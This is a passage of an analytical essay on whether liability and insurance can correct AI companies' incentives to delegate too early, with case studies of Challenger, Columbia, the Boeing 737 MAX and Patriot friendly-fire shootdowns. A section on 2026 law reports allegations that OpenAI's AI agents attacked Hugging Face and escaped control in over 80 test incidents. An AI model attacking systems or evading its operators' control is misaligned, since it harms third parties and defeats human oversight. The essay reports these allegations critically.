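Both accounts could be right. An insurer can insist on a precaution that is easy to name but has trouble telling whether the client has carried it out. Schwarcz and Wolff describe a company that uses multi-factor authentication but has forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Insurers would have the same trouble checking human oversight. If an insurer asked the hospital whether a pharmacist approves every order, the hospital would truthfully answer yes, even in the tenth month.

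AI is probably harder to insure than computer networks were. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an assessment in which generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and was under strain on five more. The main problem is that insurers cannot see which models their clients run, what the clients use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in policies that neither include nor exclude it. A premium that takes no account of AI cannot discourage anyone from delegating tasks to it.

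Several start-ups now help insurers price these risks. An employee of one start-up replied to Schwarcz and Wolff in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. The post leaves open whether insurers will spread good practices or outside checks will turn into box-ticking.

Even well-priced insurance would leave most of the judgment-proof problem unsolved. If the $800 billion company had to carry a further $200 billion of cover, its share of a $5 trillion loss would rise from 16% to 20%. The company would keep its engineers only if that share reached 40%. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability. Companies don't need cover against damages that courts won't award.

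### Private gain and shared danger

These repairs all act on companies, but individuals make the decisions, and the prospect of dying along with everyone else is not always enough incentive for them to avoid risking a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why. In one of its examples, a person deciding whether to release the largest AI model yet thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the one that threatens humanity. This person cares a great deal about the future of humanity, but cancelling the project would badly damage their career.

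Suppose an executive would want at least $500,000 to accept a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe, and would make $20 million by releasing the model, so she releases it. If each of the world's eight billion people wanted $100 to accept the same risk, the total would be $800 billion, but nobody has to pay them. The Black Hawk crews, by contrast, had nothing to gain by leaving their identification codes on the wrong setting.

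The executive's reluctance shrinks further if she believes a rival will release a similar model anyway. If holding back would cut the risk only from 1% to 0.9%, she would be giving up $20 million for something she values at about $50,000. When many people reason this way, they may all release systems that none would have released if the choice had been theirs alone. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, explaining why he stopped holding back on AI and humanoid robots: "So you can either be a spectator or a participant."

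These people see the danger and go ahead anyway, so drift does not describe what they do. If AI companies delegate too early in this way, the incentive view is right about the cause.

### Racing between companies that pay for everything

When companies are racing each other, liability can fail to stop them from dropping safety checks, even if they can pay for all the damage. Suppose two companies are competing for a $100 billion market, and the first to release its system takes all of it. If both keep a safety check or both drop it, each has an even chance of winning. If only one drops it, that company wins. Each company that drops the check adds a 0.8% chance of a $5 trillion loss, which a court would make it pay in full. Its expected cost is therefore $40 billion. The table shows one company's expected gain.

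| | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the check | $50 billion | $0 |
| Company drops the check | $60 billion | $10 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains $10 billion by dropping the check. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop it and expect $10 billion each, when they could have expected $50 billion each by keeping it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Friedman uses the term for competition between AI companies.

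Both companies bear the full expected cost of failure, so their incentives are sound by the incentive view's definition, yet both give up a check worth keeping. They do so because the prize for being first comes at the rival's expense. A defender of this view could reasonably say that incentives are not sound when companies can win such prizes. But then making companies pay for the harm they do is not enough to make their incentives sound.

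A regulator could end this race by requiring both companies to keep the check. Each would be $40 billion better off, so both should welcome the rule, as long as they trust the regulator to enforce it on the other.

If the regulator can reach only one of the two companies, the outcome is much worse. The regulated company expects to earn nothing, because its rival drops the check and takes the market. The rule still halves the danger, since only one company is now adding to it, and that may be well worth having. But it also gives the regulated company a good argument for repeal, that the market has gone to someone less careful.

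Weil thinks strict rules might drive some developers abroad. They would still be liable for harm they did in countries with strong liability laws, but courts struggle to collect from a company that has no assets there. Treaties in which countries agree to enforce one another's judgments would help. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that careless countries mostly hurt themselves, which is somewhat reassuring about accidents that stay local but hardly reassuring about a virus or a cyberattack. Liability is also a poor way to restrain governments, because they can often claim immunity from lawsuits and, as Weil notes, their officials respond more to political pressure than to costs.

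### The law in December 2026

American law did not come close to making AI companies pay for all the damage from a catastrophe. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made some AI companies liable for harm caused by their models. The state's later law, SB 53, deliberately focuses on transparency instead, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that three state laws on advanced AI cap a company's total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million. Even $3 million is less than 0.0004% of the value of an $800 billion company.

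States have therefore turned to older laws. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over a July 2026 attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI says it is strengthening its safeguards and that the July incident did not affect customer data.

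California's case against OpenAI is close to the incentive view. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of having "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says the public should not have to "bear the cost" of protecting itself from the company's experiments.

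The penalties may do little to change that. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both, they would together owe $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and to obey court orders to stop them, and these could matter more. Taking away the profit reduces the incentive to break the law, and doing so doesn't require anyone to estimate the cost of a catastrophe.

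Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and its claims include negligence and strict liability. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and has also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Personal liability might influence an executive's decisions more than a fine on the company would.

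Members of Congress have proposed going further, but none of their bills has become law. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models, limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and require "meaningful human oversight" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

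The liability provision would help with harms that a company can pay for. The limits on speed could slow a race between American companies, which liability alone might not do. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and the oversight requirement depends on a word that Green found nobody had defined.

By contrast, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, although Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, has since argued for a new attempt (Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

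AI companies also try to shape these laws. In October, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, on the grounds that the bill would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. A company with a weak incentive to be careful may also have little reason to support a law that would strengthen that incentive.

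### When lawmakers can correct incentives only in part

A company keeps its check on the AI only if its share of the potential loss exceeds a threshold, so correcting half of the incentive does not prevent half of the bad decisions. Better liability law could therefore do much to prevent disasters that companies can pay for, but very little to prevent the largest ones, which they cannot.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments need to set rules in advance, starting with compulsory audits, tests and reports of harm. They admit that regulators will face many of the difficulties that insurers failed to overcome. Weil is more sceptical of such rules. When Congress capped the liability of nuclear power plants in 1957, it also relied on detailed safety rules. Weil points out that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would do the same for the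 most advanced AI. Weil would consider requiring approval before release only as a fallback, if near misses proved too rare for penalties to work.

A regulator that doesn't know how to make an AI system safe can still forbid companies to delegate certain tasks to the system until they produce a specified amount of evidence. Someone who fully accepts the incentive view has good reason to want such a rule, since no court can collect $5 trillion from a company worth $800 billion. But the rule would depend on people continuing to follow it through long periods when nothing goes wrong.

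## Whether Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX were calculated risks or drift

NASA's demanding rules for the space shuttle required most of its systems to have enough backup to get the crew home after a failure. In March 1983 NASA waived that requirement for the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. In January 1986 one of those joints leaked, destroying the shuttle *Challenger* and killing all seven people aboard. Stiffer penalties might have stopped NASA's managers if they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, but would have had little effect if they sincerely thought the joints were safe enough.

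### The amoral calculator and the sincere believer

Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* sets out both explanations. In the first, managers are "amoral calculators" who skip a precaution when it costs more than the penalty they expect for skipping it. The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, which had a dangerous design flaw. Ford's officials compared the cost of a safer design with the cost of the accidents it would prevent, counting each death as $200,000. They calculated that the safer design would cost far more, so Ford kept making the car. If disasters happen this way, the remedy is to make each death cost the company more.

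Vaughan's own explanation is *normalisation of deviance*. People notice a departure from the standard, investigate it, and find what looks like a good reason to accept it. The accepted departure then becomes the standard for judging the next one. Unlike practical drift, this happens openly, as people discuss the problem, measure it and sign forms about it. They don't think they are doing anything wrong, so they have no reason to weigh the penalty.

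Vaughan argues that researchers have assumed calculation more often than they have found it. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed careful weighing of costs and benefits. Frank Cullen, who studied the Ford Pinto case, told her that even there, officials may have thought they were simply doing good business by the norms of their industry. But people can calculate and also think it normal to do so, and a higher price on each death might still have changed the officials' decision.

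### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Challenger's boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against burning gas. The second ring was a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

A test in 1977 showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure instead of closing as intended, which could leave the second ring useless. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not think the problem was serious, and the design stayed the same.

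The table gives the most important damage that engineers found once the shuttle was flying. (NASA's flight codes are confusing, so the dates are a better guide.)

| Flight | What engineers found | Why the next flights went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Nobody raised it at the review before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Gas had damaged first rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a test |
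| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had got past first rings, and heat had reached a second ring | Thiokol called this "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A first ring at the nozzle had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its second ring was eroded too | Engineers blamed a weak leak test and raised the test pressure |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Gas had got past first rings in two joints between segments | Nobody mentioned it at headquarters' review before the next flight |

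The original standard allowed no damage to the shuttle's O-rings. By 1984 it allowed damage of up to 0.090 inches, about 5% below the limit of what engineers had tested. A year later, one ring lost nearly twice that supposed maximum.

Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why anyone should trust the same kind of analysis for the joints between segments when the prediction had failed so badly for the nozzle joint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, replied that the prediction only applied to rings that had sealed. The ring in the nozzle joint never had, he said, and the old leak test could miss such a ring, but the stronger test would not. His answer was reasonable, and it allowed the shuttle to keep flying.

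The leak test also caused damage. Air from the test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and during launch hot gas came through the holes. When NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds it reached 88%. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew the test could do this, but they wanted to be sure each ring could seal. They then came to expect frequent damage.

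In July 1985 Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to hold until someone solved the problem or showed why it would not recur on the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s last. In December, although nobody had found a fix, Thiokol's Brian Russell recommended closing the file, and his colleague Al McDonald sent the request to NASA. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall recorded the problem as closed, an entry Mulloy later called an error.

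The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette, because people took each safe return as a reason to worry less about the next flight. Twenty-four flights had come back safely before *Challenger*'s last, but a run that long would happen 38% of the time even if each flight carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster. NASA's managers also had damaged rings as a warning, while the oil company's managers had seen no sign of trouble in their 100 clean restarts.

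### Whether the managers knew

There is a good case that NASA's managers knew what they were risking. Congress had approved the shuttle on the understanding that income from carrying satellites would cover much of its cost, so fewer flights meant less income. Thiokol's engineers had also given plain warnings. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly wrote that failure of a joint between booster segments could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly in the cold. NASA's managers challenged them harshly, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers.

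*Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Commission as finding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous. That wording does not settle whether the managers knowingly took a risk or sincerely believed the joints were safe when they should have known otherwise.

Vaughan drew on an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, and concluded that the managers had made a mistake but had not committed misconduct. Much of her evidence concerns the engineers, who had helped write the case for accepting the damage and had recommended flying each time. She reports that after the meeting on the eve of the launch, all but one of Thiokol's engineers expected more damage to the rings but not a catastrophe.

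The best evidence for her view may be that, before the launch, nobody charted damage against temperature for all past flights. The engineers thought cold was the danger, and the forecast for *Challenger* was below freezing. But when they and the managers looked back at past flights, they compared only those with damage to the joints between segments. Those flights had been in both warm and cool weather, so temperature did not seem to matter. The Commission's staff later added the flights without damage. Of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, three had damage. All four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below did. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been less than a 1% chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones.

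Someone calculating the odds would surely have started with that chart. The engineers who wanted to stop the launch had the figures and good reason to draw it, but they did not think of it either.

Vaughan goes too far, though, when she writes that no rules were broken. The Commission found that NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently did not know about this one. She is more persuasive on why senior managers could miss the problem without anyone hiding it. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and every level of review had to shorten what it received. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis of the seals, including a warning about cold, was condensed for headquarters into a single page that did not mention temperature.

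She also accepts that pressure to launch was critical. In her account, it made a long halt for more tests seem unreasonable, without anyone having to decide that the schedule was worth risking the crew's lives. A defender of the incentive view could agree with nearly all of this and point out that none of the people who approved the launch was on board. John Young, the chief astronaut, later called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about." The people with the most to lose had no say, so *Challenger* is a poor test of what happens when incentives are sound.

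### Why the pressure runs towards accidents

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general account in 1997 that combines incentives with drift. In his model, people can do a job in many ways, within three limits. The organisation goes bankrupt if the work costs too much, staff cannot keep up if it takes too much effort, and there is an accident if it becomes too careless. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first limit, and staff find easier methods to stay away from the second. Both responses tend to move the work towards the third limit.

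People notice high costs and long hours every week, but they may not discover the point at which accidents happen until they have passed it. Discussing Rasmussen's work in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) write that people mistake reliability for safety. The hospital's budget limits the number of pharmacists and the queue of orders limits the time each order gets, though neither the finance director nor the pharmacists want an overdose.

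Liability would discourage drift, but how strongly depends on how close people think the accident limit is. Wiig, in *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance*, argues that organisations cannot know how close they are unless they keep measuring their own performance, and that hospitals could learn a lot from patients and their families. Several inquiries into English maternity services found similar failures recurring despite warnings from staff and from families, who had not had years to get used to how the wards worked.

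### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The case is closer to premature delegation than *Challenger* is, because the regulator had handed much of its checking to Boeing and an automatic system could overpower the pilots. The system, called MCAS, was ordinary control software, not AI.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 737 MAX came about. After its rival Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing chose to modify the 737, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a replacement and meant that airlines would not have to pay for expensive simulator training. But the new, larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that compensated by pushing the nose down.

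MCAS was at first a minor system, meant to act only in the rare event that the nose pitched steeply upwards. During development Boeing gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, which measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. Boeing judged each change acceptable. On both flights that crashed, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not overcome it. Like the pharmacist who checked a dose against the wrong weight, the software had nothing to compare its one reading with.

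The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, was supposed to catch such a flaw. It approved the aircraft in March 2017 as the twelfth variation on the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). But Boeing's own employees, acting as the FAA's representatives, had done much of the safety analysis. The FAA kept formal authority over the approval, but much of the real authority lay with the people who had the information. Barkett and colleagues write that after decades of mostly successful cooperation, the FAA's trust in Boeing had replaced independent checking.

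The label "normalisation of deviance" suits the FAA better than it suits Boeing's engineers. Each safe aircraft gave the FAA another reason to trust the company, much as each safe flight reassured NASA. But Boeing expanded MCAS during development, before any airline had flown it, so its designers had no long run of flights that succeeded despite damage to get used to.

There is also more evidence of calculation at Boeing. The congressional investigation blamed five things, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). They included pressure to cut costs and keep to the schedule, a "culture of concealment", and conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. The investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. (The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but its account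 of cost pressure matches that of Barkett and colleagues.)

Concealment is hard to reconcile with innocent drift, because people rarely hide what they think nobody would object to. But the objection they expect may not be about safety. A manager might hide details of MCAS because a regulator could demand simulator training, while believing that the aircraft was safe. That manager would be calculating how the regulator would respond and what it would cost, but could still be wrong about the chance of a crash. On this evidence Boeing looks more calculating than NASA, but nothing here shows that its managers weighed passengers' deaths the way Ford's officials did.

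### What the crashes cost Boeing

The crashes led regulators to ground Boeing's best-selling aircraft and cost the company billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the 346 deaths come to about $3.5 billion. By that measure, Boeing may well have borne a loss as large as the one it inflicted. The incentive view requires companies to bear the losses they cause, and few come as close to doing so as Boeing did.

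Suppose that skipping a precaution on a new aircraft saves its maker $20 million, and a crash would cost the company $10 billion. Skipping it makes financial sense only if it raises the chance of a crash by less than 0.2 percentage points. These figures are invented, but two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within about two years of the model entering service. A company that understood the danger would have paid for a second sensor even if it had cost many times as much.

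The best reply from the incentive side is that managers make a company's decisions. Suppose the manager in charge of the aircraft would earn a $200,000 bonus for meeting a deadline, and would lose $4 million in future pay if a crash ended her career. She gains by skipping the precaution unless doing so adds more than 5 percentage points to the chance of a crash. She would therefore accept a risk 25 times as large as her employer should. If the aircraft crashed, passengers would die and shareholders would pay most of the $10 billion.

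This may explain much of what happened, but not why a company with billions at stake would pay its managers that way. Boeing's directors and shareholders had strong reasons to reward caution. Either they had little control over their managers or they too underestimated the danger. If they underestimated it, making the company pay more for crashes would not have helped much, since it already had more than enough reason to be careful.

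The decision to keep the 737 MAX flying after the first crash is harder to explain by ignorance. Everyone at Boeing knew by then that a new aircraft had crashed, yet airlines flew the model for more than four months until the second crash. Grounding it would have cost a great deal immediately, whereas a second crash was only a possibility. An amoral calculator might have taken that chance, and so might a manager who sincerely believed that pilots could now cope. In either case, the company's large potential loss did not prevent the decision.

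Vaughan adds that punishment can backfire. A heavy fine leaves an organisation with less money, which increases the cost-cutting pressure that helped cause the trouble. If a company dismisses the manager but keeps the same deadlines and budget, the replacement will face the same choices.

### Columbia, seventeen years later

NASA offers a rare chance to see how an organisation behaves after it has suffered the consequences of a disaster. In February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punctured a wing. Sedlar and colleagues, citing the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, report that the tank had shed foam on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA originally classed the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, but downgraded it to an "action item" months before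 the disaster because it happened so often.

They also cite a study by Dillon and colleagues, who counted the anomalies NASA reported before and after the two disasters. Early missions produced far more reports than the missions just before each accident. Dillon and colleagues thought it more likely that engineers had stopped regarding some problems as anomalies than that they had fixed them.

Everyone at NASA in 2003 must have known what losing a shuttle meant. This counts against the idea that organisations become careless only because they have never experienced a serious failure. The incentives may still have been unsound, since the people judging the foam were again not the ones flying. NASA also seems to have learned too narrow a lesson from *Challenger*. It redesigned the booster joint, and the new joint never destroyed a shuttle, but NASA kept or resumed the habit of treating familiar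 damage as safe, this time with a different part.

### What case studies can and cannot show

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 to find out how widely normalisation of deviance applies. They found 33 studies of it in dangerous industries, including health care, oil and gas, railways and aviation. People getting used to risk, managers pressing for output, and long periods in which nothing bad happened came up in all the main groups of industries, though not in every study. Eleven of the 14 health care studies discussed pressure for output, but only three discussed people getting used to risk, which is a reason for caution in applying the theory to the hospital's pharmacists.

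Barkett and colleagues overstate the review's findings when they say it found "consistent evidence" of these dynamics in every sector. Thirteen of the 33 studies were conceptual and collected no new data, and most of the others started from accidents, lawsuits or reported errors. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, and they call their own conclusions preliminary.

A few of the studies looked at people doing their ordinary jobs, and two of these groups bear directly on the incentive view. In one study, experienced pilots described getting used to flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced pilots. Another reported that firefighters sometimes skipped safety checks before entering damaged buildings. Both groups could die from their own shortcuts, so they were not passing the risk on to others. Experienced pilots may also be better at flying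 in storms, and a firefighter who skips a check may be trying to reach someone inside. Still, the danger to their own lives did not make them follow procedure.

Studies that begin with a disaster also cannot easily establish what people believed before it. Managers facing blame have good reason to insist that they thought everything was safe. Vaughan partly avoids this problem by relying on documents from before the accident, but a manager who was knowingly gambling would also have written that the risk was acceptable.

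The other, which also limits Snook's account of the shootdown, is that they leave out the accepted risks that caused no harm. Engineers expected a new, reusable spacecraft to come back with some damage, and NASA could not have flown it if it had stopped for every defect. Suppose NASA knowingly accepted 500 defects over the life of the shuttle, and two of them each destroyed an orbiter. Investigators would be tempted to blame the trail of analyses, waivers and signatures they found behind both disasters, even though the other 498 defects would have left much the same trail.

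## Whether military crews question an automated system they trust

Unlike the people who approved *Challenger*'s launch, soldiers in a Patriot missile battery can die from their own mistakes. Patriot is an American air defence system whose computers track and classify objects in the sky and guide missiles towards the hostile ones. Nine of the 11 targets that US Patriot batteries engaged during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. The computer had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles.

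### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including a failure to answer an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the Army should have used narrower criteria, based on the threat Iraq was known to pose.

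MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot crews see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. That night the icon showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent the aircraft an identification signal and got no reply. This check was weaker than it seems, because the computer already counted silence as a sign of a hostile missile.

The Tornado sent no identification signal because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Crews had a procedure for flying without identification, but this crew could use it only if they knew the equipment had failed. The missile battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of signal. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes probably would not have helped if the aircraft's equipment had lost all power.

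The soldiers had almost no other way to learn that the icon was wrong. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that information passed poorly between air defence units throughout the war, and that a battery could be "very much alone".

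The Ministry of Defence gives the crew's decision time as about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives it as less than ten seconds. The Ministry's figure is probably more reliable because it comes from an inquiry into this accident. It suggests that the crew had time to wait, and the board found that if they had, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

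But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats and spent little time learning to spot false alarms. They fired in self-defence and broke no rule of engagement.

### The order that launched a missile at an F/A-18

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that one of the contractor's engineers told him the automatic mode's logic had been adapted from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been an enemy warhead, but Patriot operates in lower airspace, which is full of friendly aircraft.

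The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed that instruction because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception, and crews used the mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before the system fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own radar seeker found no ballistic missile and locked onto an F/A-18 that happened to be there.

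Blind trust is a poor explanation for this second shootdown. The commanders had begun to doubt the system and had added a safeguard, and the director had not decided to shoot at anything. The director ordered the batteries to prepare to fire, but they were set to automatic, so they fired. Hawley writes that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the heat of the moment.

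The crew could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to do so, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. The prospect of harsher punishment might have led the director to check the batteries' mode beforehand, but it could not have affected the decision to fire, because he did not know he was making one.

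### The two errors

A crew that sees a missile icon can mistakenly fire at a friendly aircraft or hold its fire while a real missile hits. Suppose the aircraft carries two people and the missile would kill ten soldiers. The table shows how many people on the crew's own side would die.

| | The target is a missile | The target is a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Crew fires | 0 | 2 |
| Crew holds fire | 10 | 0 |

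If the crew are 99% sure that the icon shows a real missile, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 if they fire and 9.9 if they hold fire. Firing is the better choice whenever the chance of a real missile is more than one in six.

A defender of the incentive view could point out that the crew would be among the ten and the two airmen would be strangers. The crew may well have cared more about their own lives. But firing is still the better choice in the table, which gives every life equal weight, so what they did can be explained without selfishness.

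Punishing crews for mistaken shots would be a poor remedy. A crew who were 99% sure that a missile was real would hold their fire only if the punishment seemed as bad to them as 990 deaths. Crews who feared a mistake that much would also hold their fire when the missile was real.

The crew's confidence in the icon therefore mattered far more than their incentives, and the confidence it deserved depended on how many real missiles there were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, more than 4,000 for each of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the computer mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a ballistic missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. About 69% of the icons would then represent real missiles, and the crew should fire.

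Now suppose the computer mistook aircraft for *anti-radiation* missiles just as often, but there was only a one-in-ten chance that Iraq would fire even one at a Patriot battery during the war. There would again be about four false alarms, but on average only 0.1 real missiles. The icon would be right about 2% of the time, so the crew should hold their fire.

These error rates are invented, but the war's record fits the same pattern. Nine of the ten supposed ballistic missiles that US batteries engaged were real, while the only supposed anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case proves little, but a crew who had trained on the threats in Iraq would have had a reason to be more suspicious of an anti-radiation missile icon than of a ballistic missile icon.

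In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol argued that with Iraq's air force grounded, there was no reason to fire at any aeroplane. The Army had in fact given Patriot no role against aircraft in this war, but such a rule could not protect an aeroplane that the crew mistook for a missile.

### Why the crews believed the system

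Hawley traces the crews' trust to the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, the Army was proud of Patriot's apparent success against Scuds and paid little attention to stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against reliance on automatic mode. He argued the point with the people who developed the system and its training, but "got nowhere". After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

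Hawley is the source for that story, and he has an interest in having been right. But the British board and the Defense Science Board separately reported that the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not reflect the test results. The programme's managers assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, but never tested whether they could.

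By 2003, Patriot operators were poorly prepared to question the system. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army admitted in a briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills needed to track aircraft "atrophy". The Army's own board criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

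Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, complained of the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Some crews were more doubtful. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, described operators seeing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), he recalls them wondering whether a target was real or "a figment of a computer's imagination".

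Those operators did question the system, but knowing that some icons are false is not enough to identify which ones. A crew needs another source of information to do that, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had hardly any. General Vane, describing to Hawley's laboratory how hard it is to stay alert, spoke of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The incentive view explains the behavior of developers and officials somewhat better than that of the crews. Developers and officials knew, or could have known, about the test results, and they would not be in the battery or flying past it. They tended to dismiss operators' mistakes in tests as isolated training problems that someone could fix later, and mostly nobody did. An official who wants to field an upgrade on time has a reason to treat the mistakes as minor.

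Hawley also writes that the Army "edged into" the situation "by degrees", as each improvement to Patriot left operators with less to control and more to monitor, while their training and the methods for testing them stayed much the same. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, likewise considers causes beyond the crews, presenting the Patriot shootdowns as a case of flawed software development and procurement.

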